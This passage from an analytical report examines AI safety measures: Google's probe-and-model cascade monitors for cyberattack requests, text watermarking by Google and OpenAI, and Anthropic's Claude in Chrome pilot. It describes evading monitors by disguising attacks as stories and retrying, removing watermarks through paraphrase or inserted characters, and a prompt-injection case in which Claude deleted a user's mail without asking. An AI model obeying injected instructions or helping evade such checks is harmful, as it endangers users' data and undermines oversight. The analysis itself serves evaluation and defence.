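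Another approach is to take a moving average of the probe's scores along the text and keep the highest value. A linear probe used this way missed 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs. Long inputs have hundreds of thousands of positions, so some harmless passage will often score highly by chance.

The researchers chose a compromise for most of their further tests. The probe they chose slides a ten-token window along the input, computes an attention-weighted average within each window and keeps the highest average. The table compares it with the alternatives. The last column covers attacks that another Gemini model disguised as part of a story.

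| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
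| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitor | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |

Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times more expensive because the stored values no longer fit in the memory of Google's chips. The researchers preferred a better design trained on short inputs. The saving mattered because they trained each design 100 times and also ran an automated search that tried about 2,500 designs.

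### The weights and what they imply

A lower threshold on the probe's score catches more attacks but flags more harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Flagging ordinary requests has a weight of 50, missing attacks has a weight of 5, and flagging harmless security questions has a weight of 2. A one-point rise in the percentage of ordinary requests flagged therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in the percentage of attacks missed. The researchers explain that attacks are rare (the paper's wording is "true negatives", presumably a mistake), that they almost never want to flag an ordinary request, and that they can accept occasionally flagging a security question.

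It would be easy to conclude that Google considers one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack. But the weights apply to rates, and the groups behind those rates differ enormously in size. One percent of harmless traffic is a huge number of requests, while one percent of attacks may be fewer than one. The implied value of a single error therefore depends on how common attacks are:

harm of one missed attack ÷ harm of one false flag = (5 / 50) × (harmless requests ÷ attacks)

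If ten requests in a million are attacks, the ratio is 0.1 × 99,999, or about 10,000. One missed attack then counts as much as 10,000 wrongly flagged requests, which is almost the opposite of what the weights seem to mean.

The same reasoning applies to security questions, whose weight of 2 is one twenty-fifth of the weight for ordinary requests. A mistaken flag counts equally in both groups if security questions are one twenty-fifth as common. If they are a hundredth as common, each wrongly flagged security question counts four times as much as a wrongly flagged ordinary request, although the researchers evidently meant to be more tolerant of these mistakes. The weight seems to have had no effect on the threshold. According to the paper's overview of its data, the examples used to set the threshold included only ordinary requests and short attacks, with no harmless security questions. The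 weight affected only the scores used to compare finished classifiers.

### A million requests

Suppose Gemini receives a million requests, ten of which are attacks. The selected probe flags 0.7% of the harmless requests, or about 7,000, and misses 8.6% of the attacks, so it catches about nine. About one flag in 770 is correct. At one minute per flag, a person would need about 117 hours to review them all.

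Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm an attack does and what happens to a flagged request. If a flag leads to a refusal, 7,000 people fail to get an answer. If it only triggers a second check, most of them may notice nothing. The probe is better than no monitor if preventing one attack is worth more than about 770 false flags. The implied value is 10,000, well above that threshold.

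The result would look much the same at any other attack rate, which reveals a weakness in the method:

| Attacks per million requests | False flags per attack caught | Implied harm of one missed attack, in false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,700 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 770 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 100 |

With fixed weights, the assumed harm of each attack rises as attacks become rarer, even though rarity does not make an attack more damaging. A developer who considered one missed attack as bad as 1,000 false flags would want this probe at ten attacks per million and reject it at one per million. To apply that judgement, the developer would have to estimate the attack rate and change the weights whenever the estimate changed. Kramár and colleagues do not publish an attack rate for Gemini, so nobody outside Google can calculate what the weights imply for Gemini's real traffic.

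### The weights that Google abandoned

The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because, according to an appendix, the lower weight seemed to reduce false positives but left "extremely high false negative rates". With a weight of 1, the selected design flags 0.21% of ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, and 2.0% of short harmless security questions instead of 6.7%. But it misses 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 69.6% of disguised attacks instead of 42.5%.

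In the example with ten attacks in a million requests, the old setting flags about 2,100 harmless requests and catches 8.3 attacks, while the new one flags 7,000 and catches 9.1. Google therefore accepted 4,900 more false flags to catch 0.8 more attacks, or about 6,000 false flags for each additional attack caught. This trade is worthwhile under the new weights, which treat a missed attack as equal to 10,000 false flags, but not under the old ones, which treated it as equal to 2,000.

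The researchers chose the weight of 5 because they found the error rates under the old weight unacceptable, not because they had estimated the harm from each kind of error. This is a reasonable way to find out which error rates are acceptable, since few people could say in advance whether catching an attack justifies 2,000 or 10,000 false flags. But it means that the formula reflects their judgement of the results and doesn't justify it. The automated search, which they ran early in the project, used yet another set of weights, with 200 for flagging ordinary requests and 4 for missing attacks. They also tried hard cutoffs on the false positive rate, much like Anthropic's ceilings, but found the sudden jumps in the score confusing.

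The choice of weights affects whether a probe or a full language model looks better. Under the old weights, the selected probe had a weighted error of 0.88%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.94% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster and less expensive model, at 1.32%. Under the new weights, Flash came first at 2.04%, ahead of Pro at 2.21% and the selected probe at 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues write that their best probe outperforms all the language models, but these figures do not support that. Their other claim, that the best probes perform about as well as Flash and Pro at a tiny fraction of the cost, is a fairer reading.

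Probes are also easier to adjust, because an engineer can move a probe's threshold in small steps after training. A language model that answers yes or no has no such setting, so the researchers tried to adjust Flash and its relatives by rewriting the instructions. None of their eight new prompts improved on the original for both false positives and false negatives. Each one mostly exchanged the former for the latter.

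### Adding a second stage

Google could remove many of the probe's false alarms with a cascade, sending every request the probe flags to Gemini 2.5 Flash and acting only if Flash agrees. Flash wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary requests and misses 8.6% of attacks. If its mistakes were independent of the probe's, the cascade would reduce the 7,000 false alarms to 21 and keep about eight of the nine attacks the probe had caught. Google would need to run Flash on only 0.7% of traffic.

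The estimate of 21 false flags comes from multiplying the two classifiers' average error rates. It is almost certainly too low, because both classifiers find the same requests difficult. The probe flagged the 7,000 harmless requests because they resemble attacks, so many would probably look suspicious to Flash too. Flash's false positive rate on harmless security questions is 14.1%. If that rate applied to the 7,000, about 990 false flags would remain, though the true number for this example is unknown.

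Overlap between missed attacks has the opposite effect. If Flash missed the same attacks as the probe, the second check would lose no additional attacks, and the system would still catch nine. Developers therefore need to test the whole cascade on one set of requests, because separate tests of its parts do not show how their errors overlap.

Google's cascade is more flexible than this example because it has two thresholds. The system passes requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash for a decision. Flash can therefore catch attacks that the probe scored slightly too low and clear harmless requests that it scored slightly too high. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the first stage never refuses a request on its own.

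To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every request to the language model, Flash. They then hand the requests with the lowest and highest probe scores back to the probe, starting where each avoided call to Flash adds the least error. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies a request that Flash gets wrong. As a result, the error was lowest when Flash handled only about 8% of requests, although one appendix gives the figure as roughly 3%.

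A cascade had a lower error than running Flash on everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Flash for the second stage was less accurate and cost more, even without counting Pro's hidden reasoning.

### How certain the results are

The ranking of the best systems is much less certain than the difference in cost. The researchers warn that most of the cascades they plotted have overlapping 95% confidence intervals. When they repeatedly resampled the training runs, their selected probe beat the older designs almost every time, winning 100% of comparisons with the linear probes and more than 99% with the ordinary attention probe. It beat the best design from the automated search only 51% of the time.

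The intervals for probes and language models also measure different things. A probe's interval shows how much the result would vary if Google trained another 100 versions and picked the best again. Flash's interval shows the uncertainty from having a limited number of test requests, which also affects the probes but isn't included in their intervals. Some of the test sets were probably small. Every published error rate on harmless multi-turn security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be seven mistakes and Flash's 19.7% would be twelve, a gap that could easily be chance.

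The researchers calculate the cascade's interval by treating its error as approximately a weighted average of the probe's and Flash's errors. But the cascade's measured error is lower than both, which a weighted average cannot be. The cascade does better because it sends Flash the requests that are hard for the probe, and the approximation leaves this out. The researchers also found the best operating point by plotting results for different thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one setting, but it still makes the best point look slightly better than it would on new requests.

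These problems weaken the claim that the cascade is more accurate than Flash alone, but that matters less to a developer that wouldn't have run Flash on every request anyway. The basic case for using a probe holds even if its true error is somewhat higher than Flash's, because it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

### Attackers who adapt

The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, and Flash missed 21%. To rule out disguises that simply made the requests harmless, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the one a version without safety training gave to the original question. On a separate set of publicly known jailbreaks, the probe did better than Flash, missing 2.4% against 8.7%. The probe seems to handle familiar tricks fairly well but rewritten requests poorly.

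An attacker does not need much skill to exploit this. In one experiment, an attacking model had ten turns to get past the monitor and learned after each turn whether it had succeeded. It did no better than a model that made ten fresh attempts without feedback. Persistence alone is effective. If a disguised request has a 20% chance of success each time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

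The weighted formula gives Google limited information about determined attackers. According to the same overview of the data, the researchers set the threshold using plain-language attacks, none of them jailbreaks. The 8.6% miss rate is therefore a reasonable estimate for people who ask openly but a poor one for people who try again after a refusal. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggest combining them with user-level measures.

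### Why Google deployed the probes anyway

Google put probes for detecting cyberattacks into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this deployment. They do not describe how Google made the decision, but judging by their figures, it was probably fairly easy. Training a model to refuse had not been reliable enough, and having a full language model read every request was too expensive. A probe adds almost no computation, so even a modest reduction in harm could justify it. The main safety drawback is false flags, which Google can reduce by raising the threshold or eliminate by switching the probe off. The probe is less useful because it is weak against adaptive attackers, but it is still no worse than having no monitor unless Google relaxes other safeguards because of it.

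Google's safety framework did not strictly require these probes. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could greatly increase the risk of severe harm, and lower alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may be approaching a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard security challenges in one set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google kept its cyberattack mitigations in place as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduced the risk.

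Google had also done some work toward estimating the benefit. For the same report, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each step had cost the attackers and how much of it AI might automate, and the company used this work to judge how effective its mitigations were. Such an estimate could help put a value on a missed attack, but the probe researchers do not use one when they explain their weights.

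The paper gives no results from live use. It does not report what share of real requests the probes flag, how many of those flags are correct, or what happens to a flagged request. It also does not specify whether Google deployed the second stage or which threshold it uses. The tests included real traffic with personal information removed, and the researchers took the training and test requests from different Google products to check that the probe would work on a product it wasn't trained on. That makes the 0.7% false positive rate more believable than a figure from invented prompts. But the ordinary requests in the test were all about coding, so the rate across all of Gemini's users could be quite different.

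Google's next safety documents add little. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published a month after the probe paper, the new model was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold, but remained below the critical level. Google continued to deploy mitigations, but the card does not name them or give their error rates. Its only figure on unjustified refusals is a change of −0.08% from the previous model on an automated test of borderline prompts, which does not show how often a probe interrupts a programmer with a legitimate question.

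## Text watermarking: why Google adopted it and OpenAI waited

Google published no results from live use of its probes, but it did publish some for text watermarking. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Anyone with the right key can check a passage for the pattern and judge whether the model wrote it. Developers hope this will reduce the harm from people passing off machine-written text as human, for instance in school essays, fake reviews and propaganda.

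Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024. OpenAI had a working watermark by then but didn't add it to ChatGPT until October 2026, when it did so to comply with European law. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on safety research at OpenAI, recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that he proposed a scheme there in 2022, and he describes Google's method as based on it.

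### How a secret key marks a text

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. After the words "The morning was", it might give "cold" a 50% chance, "grey" 30% and "quiet" 20%. All three would read well, so a watermark can influence the choice without spoiling the sentence.

Google's method, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a tournament. Software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to assign every possible next token a 0 or 1 for each round. These digits look random to anyone without the key and change at every position in the text.

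In a tournament of two rounds, the model draws four candidates, say "cold", "grey", "cold" and "quiet". Suppose the digit for the first round is 0 for "cold" and 1 for the other two words. "Grey" beats the first "cold", and "quiet" beats the second. In the second round, "grey" has a 0 and "quiet" has a 1, so the model writes "quiet". When two candidates have the same digit, the winner is picked at random.

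A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates, but software can calculate each word's chance of winning without drawing any. If p is a word's probability before a round and q is the total probability of all words with a 1 in that round, the word's new probability is p × (2 − q) if its digit is 1 and p × (1 − q) if its digit is 0. In the example, q is 0.5 in the first round and 0.55 in the second:

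| Word | Original probability | Digit in round 1 | After round 1 | Digit in round 2 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 50% | 0 | 25% | 1 | 36.25% |
| grey | 30% | 1 | 45% | 0 | 20.25% |
| quiet | 20% | 1 | 30% | 1 | 43.5% |

"Quiet" is now the most likely word, but only at this position. The digits will be different elsewhere, and averaged over all possible digits, each word keeps its original probability. So the watermark doesn't have to make the model's writing worse or make it favour certain words.

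To check a passage, a detector uses the same key to recover the digits of the words in it. About half the digits will be 1s if a person or another model wrote the text, and more than half if the watermarked model did. The size of the excess depends on how much choice the model had. If both candidates in a first-round match are the same word, the key has no influence and the winner has a 1 half the time. If they are different words, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so the chance is three quarters. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the candidates are the same word 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), and the average digit is

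0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.75 = 0.655.

A passage of 200 such tokens would have about 131 ones in the first round alone, compared with about 100 in ordinary text. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 100,000 would have a count that high by chance. But if the model is 99% sure of each token, as it may be when it copies out a quotation or a calculation, the average digit is only 0.505. The passage would then have about 101 ones, which is too close to 100 to be evidence of a watermark.

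### Google's test on 20 million responses

Google's researchers described SynthID-Text in *Nature* in October 2024. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), they analysed about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without, and judged quality by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Google reported that the ratings in this randomised live test differed by 0.01% for one kind and 0.02% for the other, and concluded that users had not noticed any loss of quality.

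The test produced far fewer ratings than its 20 million responses, because few people rate an answer. If one response in 100 receives a rating, 20 million responses give 200,000 ratings. With two equal groups and 70% of ratings positive, the share of positive ratings would have to differ by about 0.4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A test that precise could still rule out a watermark that made Gemini noticeably worse for the average user. It would not reveal damage confined to an unusual kind of request, such as poetry in a strict metre, where small changes of wording matter more.

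Ratings had misled OpenAI about an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but they were a better way to test whether Google's watermark made answers worse. The watermark was not trained to please anyone, so there was no obvious reason for it to raise ratings while lowering quality.

Speed also mattered. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told Axios that a sophisticated method is useless if a company cannot run it at the scale of its products. SynthID-Text adds little delay to each word because the tournament only adjusts probabilities that the model has already calculated.

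So Google had measured a safety downside close to zero. By the rule p × B > C, even a small benefit would justify adoption, so Google did not need to claim a large one. Google DeepMind (2024) had already said in May that SynthID was no "silver bullet" and described it as a building block for better identification tools.

### The detector that OpenAI kept back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a tool that could reliably detect essays written with ChatGPT but had not released it. The report, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, draws on internal documents and unnamed sources. It says staff had debated the project for roughly two years. The tool had been ready for about a year, and one source said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

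The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) adds that the method was said to be 99.9% effective, given enough text, and did not affect quality. The figure means little without the false positive rate and the amount of text needed. Still, worse writing was evidently not OpenAI's reason for holding the tool back, so a live test like Google's would not have settled the argument.

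OpenAI was worried about how its users would react. In April 2023 it commissioned a survey in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In its own survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it adopted watermarks.

Later accounts often leave out half of that last question. The Decoder reports only that a detector would put off nearly a third of users, and other news sites shortened the finding in the same way. But on the day the story appeared, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the newspaper's full sentence in *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024): users said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks "and a rival didn’t". The question assumed a rival without watermarks, so the answers don't show what users would do if every company marked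 its text.

OpenAI gave its own reasons that weekend in an update to an earlier post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said the watermark was highly accurate and held up well against local changes such as paraphrasing, but was weaker when someone translated the whole text or had another model reword it. A user could also evade detection by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting those characters. This works because each word's pattern depends on the tokens before it. ChatGPT chooses each word with the special characters in place, but the detector runs on the text without them and so checks for a different pattern.

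OpenAI's other main reason for waiting was that a watermark could "stigmatize" AI as a writing aid for people who are not native English speakers. Users feared false accusations, but stigma could arise even when the detector correctly identified text from ChatGPT, because a reader might wrongly infer that the writer had cheated or contributed nothing. A more accurate detector would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

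OpenAI also pointed out that even a low false positive rate produces many false positives when people check a lot of text. It was considering metadata instead, which would attach a signed record to a document. A valid signature can't occur by chance, so there would be no false positives, but the record is lost when a user copies the text into another document.

These objections are serious, but easy evasion reduces a watermark's benefit without making it harmful. A careless student may still be caught, though people who know how to remove the mark are unaffected. The risks of false accusations and of harm to non-native speakers are more than a loss of benefit, and they depend mostly on who can use the detector and what they do with the result. OpenAI staff had discussed giving the detector to teachers. A company can also embed a watermark and keep the detector to itself, which protects users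 from hasty accusations but leaves the public with little benefit.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI staff discussed the watermark in June 2024 and decided to look at less controversial options. They also wanted a plan by autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. Without one, according to internal documents, the company would risk its "credibility as responsible actors".

### What users said and what they did

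Google and OpenAI had measured different drawbacks of watermarking. Google tested whether people rated watermarked answers lower when they couldn't see the watermark, while OpenAI asked people what they would do if they knew about it. A watermark could easily pass the first test and fail the second, since a student who likes ChatGPT's essays may stop using it once the teacher can identify them as AI-written.

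Stated intentions are a poor basis for a forecast, however. Saying in a survey that you would leave is easier than giving up a familiar product. "Less" is also vague. Assuming the 30% used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, total use would fall by 15% if all of them halved their use, but by 1.5% if only one in ten did. OpenAI's published findings don't show which figure is more realistic, and only the 15% drop would seriously threaten the business.

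OpenAI has since reported on its help page that earlier tests in ChatGPT showed no change in thumbs-down ratings "or other product measures" when it introduced watermarking. The page gives no sample sizes and does not say whether users were told about the watermark. If they were not, the result agrees with Google's but does not test the survey's prediction.

A better test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of users that their text was watermarked and compare their usage with that of a group whose text was unmarked. This would still understate the effect if no teacher or employer had a detector, because the watermark would have no practical consequences for users. To measure the response it was worried about, OpenAI would have had to make detection possible, which was the step it was trying to decide on.

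Neither company measured watermarking's benefit to society. Willison argues that the benefit would be small because a determined cheat can switch to a model without a watermark, so watermarking is ineffective and puts the company that adopts it at a competitive disadvantage.

His argument is strongest when few companies use watermarks. If half of all machine-written essays come from models that watermark their text, 40% of students hand them in unedited, and the detector recognises 92% of those, it would find 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.92, or about 18% of machine-written essays. If those models produced 90% of the essays, it would find 33%. A rule that applies to every company therefore makes each watermark more useful, as well as reducing the risk of losing users to a rival. The calculation assumes that students would not respond by editing more, though some surely would.

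### What European law required

The European Union's AI Act supplied such a rule. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a form that software can read. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* explains that organisations that use AI have separate duties. They must, for example, disclose deepfakes and AI-generated texts on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed.

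The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems on the market before then have until 2 December to comply, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. OpenAI did not face this fine when it chose not to act in 2024.

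The law does not say how well a watermark must work. A study for the European Commission (2026) judges techniques on effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability (whether one detection method works across companies and technologies). It calls existing techniques promising but sets no pass mark. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking*, also reports no clear legal benchmark, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI's method will be good enough.

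A voluntary code of practice fills in some details, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. It exempts code snippets and any output shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words), which includes many everyday chatbot answers.

OpenAI started with media other than text. According to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it added Google's SynthID watermark to images on 19 May and to audio on 31 July. In August an OpenAI help page still described marking text as a goal. On 5 October the company announced that it would watermark text in the EU, using its own method, textGrain, rather than SynthID.

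The watermark covers text that eligible users in the EU generate with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, on all subscription plans. OpenAI planned to introduce it over several weeks. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default. Companies anywhere that build on OpenAI's models through its API can turn on the watermark for selected models.

OpenAI remained unconvinced about text watermarking. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls the technique an early technology with significant limitations and says that views about its benefits are still developing. In keeping with that view, OpenAI adopted watermarking where the law applied, left it optional elsewhere and gave the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations.

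Google and Anthropic differ in which text they say they watermark. Google DeepMind describes SynthID as marking text from the Gemini app and website, but it is unclear whether Google also marks text that other companies generate through its API. Google signed the EU code in July (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Anthropic applies a version of SynthID-Text everywhere, and its *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content* says the watermark covers all text from supported Claude models, including through the API. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

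Outside Europe, the situation OpenAI asked about in its survey now exists with the companies reversed, since Claude has a watermark and ChatGPT by default does not. If many people avoid marked text when a rival offers unmarked text, Claude should lose some use there. Researchers could also compare ChatGPT's use inside and outside the EU before and after October 2026. Neither comparison would be as reliable as a randomised test, because new models, prices and advertising also affect use, and many users will never hear about the watermark.

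### How well the new watermark works

At each step, textGrain prepares several versions of the model's probabilities, which average out to the original ones, instead of running a tournament. If two words have chances of 60% and 40%, one version might make them 80% and 20% and another 40% and 60%. The secret key selects a version, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from it, so the same question can still produce varied answers. OpenAI says it built its own method to gain more control over the balance between this variety and the strength of the signal. It also says that in its tests textGrain recognised at least as much marked text as SynthID.

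OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. At that setting, it detected about 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones in answers about psychology. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has few ways to phrase a correct answer. Results also varied by language: in a test with 500 prompts translated into all the official EU languages, the basic version detected 69% of Spanish passages but only 42.2% of Romanian ones. OpenAI can strengthen the signal for languages with low detection rates, and did so for those below 60%.

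Editing weakens detection more. In another test on 400-token English passages, the detector recognised about 92% of unedited text, 66% of text with a tenth of its words replaced by synonyms, and 17% with a quarter replaced. The drop is steep because changing one word also disturbs the pattern in the words that follow. If each position depended on its own token and the two before it, replacing 10% of tokens at random would leave 73% of positions intact (0.9³), and replacing 25% would leave 42%.

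These rates show why OpenAI still worries about false accusations. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, each about 400 tokens long, of which ChatGPT wrote 500. The detector would wrongly flag about 95 of the other 9,500. If students had handed in ChatGPT's text unedited, the detector would correctly flag about 460 essays, so one flag in six would be wrong. If they had replaced a quarter of the words, it would correctly flag only 85, and more than half of all flags would be wrong.

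Keeping the detector away from schools avoids those accusations for now, but it also prevents most people who might benefit from the watermark from checking for it. The first year of marked text in Europe may therefore provide more evidence of the technique's downsides for OpenAI than of how much deception it prevents.

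## A limited pilot: Claude in the browser

A user can lose private email or money when a safeguard on a browser agent fails, whereas a failed watermark leaves readers no worse off than before. In August 2025 Anthropic released a browser agent, Claude for Chrome (now called Claude in Chrome), to about 1,000 volunteers, although more than one in ten attacks still succeeded in the company's own tests.

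### How prompt injection works

The agent is a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms, using accounts the user is already logged in to. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from information. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger writes instructions into the page, and the model may follow them as though the user had typed them.

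Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests. One of the emails contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward confidential messages to an outside address. Browsers make the problem worse because any page, advertisement or document can contain such hidden instructions, and because an agent that controls a browser can take many different actions.

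Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, a prompt injection is an attack on the user. A developer can therefore ask the user for help, for instance by having the agent request approval before it sends anything.

### What Anthropic knew at the start

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. In one test without the defences, Claude received an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and it deleted the user's mail without asking. On a separate set of four attack types that exploit browser features, such as invisible form fields, the defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

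Users decided which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked for confirmation before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. Anthropic also gave Claude standing instructions on handling sensitive data, and blocked its access to financial services, adult content and pirated material. The company had begun to build and test classifiers to detect suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

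A user's chance of coming to harm depends on both the 11.2% attack success rate and how often they meet an attack. If one task in 1,000 involved a page with hidden instructions, about one task in 9,000 would go wrong. Anthropic ran the tests in an autonomous mode with fewer confirmations, so people who checked each risky action had some extra protection. But the tests covered only attacks that Anthropic had thought of.

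Anthropic argued that internal testing could not reproduce the variety of real browsing, and that other browser agents were already appearing. Attacks also succeeded less often against the extension with its defenses than against Computer Use, an existing feature that let Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated his expectation from two days earlier that the whole idea of such an extension was "fatally flawed", but he gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

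Anthropic said it wanted to consider more kinds of attack and get the percentages "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. It did not announce what result would be good enough to do so.

### From 1,000 users to general release

Three weeks later, Anthropic increased the number of users tenfold. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

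| Date | Who had access | Attack success rate published with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Max, the most expensive individual plan | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | None |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | None |
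| 26 August 2026 | General release on all paid plans, with automatic approval of actions | 0% to 0.3% for the newest models |

These rates come from three different tests, so they do not form a trend. For the November figures, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks Claude Sonnet 4 encountered, 13.8% succeeded without safeguards, 10.7% with the August safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones. For Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default model in October, the rates were 12.0%, 11.1% and 2.4%. The August safeguards had halved the success rate on the original test, but on this one they reduced it by less than a quarter for either model. Pilot users therefore had less protection than the first figures suggested.

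Anthropic said the improvements had informed its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers, but warned that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". An outside test supports the warning. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that when the security firm Gray Swan tested strong attacks on Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate for 100 attempts would be 99%. The gap suggests that some scenarios were far more resistant than others.

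By the general release, Anthropic no longer expected users to approve each step. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that probes scan what Claude reads, and a classifier blocks any proposed action that does not match the user's request. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

Anthropic had also retired its original test because none of its attacks succeeded against the newest models, even without the probes and the classifier. The replacement uses stronger attacks by professional red-teamers. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* adds that Opus 4.5 with probes also had a 0% attack success rate on the original test. On the new test, the rate for the same setup was 16.7%. A rate near zero may therefore mean only that the test has become too easy.

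With both the probes and the action classifier, no attack in the new test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic judged to be of low severity. Anthropic ran each of the test's 129 scenarios ten times per configuration. As a rule of thumb, if none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,290 attempts, that limit is about 0.2%. But the ten runs of each scenario are very similar, and if they count as a single attempt, the limit rises to 2.3%. The red-teamers wrote their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker who could practise on the current system might do better.

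### Flaws that the attack rates did not cover

Outside researchers found other ways to take control of the agent by exploiting faults in the extension's software. BeyondMachines describes one fault that let a website send commands to Claude as if the user had typed them. Researchers reported it on 26 December 2025, eight days after Anthropic opened the extension to all paid plans. Anthropic patched it, according to TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission prompts*.

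In April 2026 the security firm LayerX reported that other browser extensions, even ones with no special permissions, could misuse Claude's access to services such as Gmail. Anthropic released a fix on 6 May, but LayerX considered it only partial, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic Claude in Chrome Extension Vulnerable to Hijacking*. Anthropic had limited commands from other extensions to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's mail, documents and calendar. In July another firm, Manifold Security, showed that a malicious extension could still start them. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) confirmed that the flaw was unpatched on 14 July. In the default mode at the time, the user had to approve the task, but in the hands-off mode it ran without approval.

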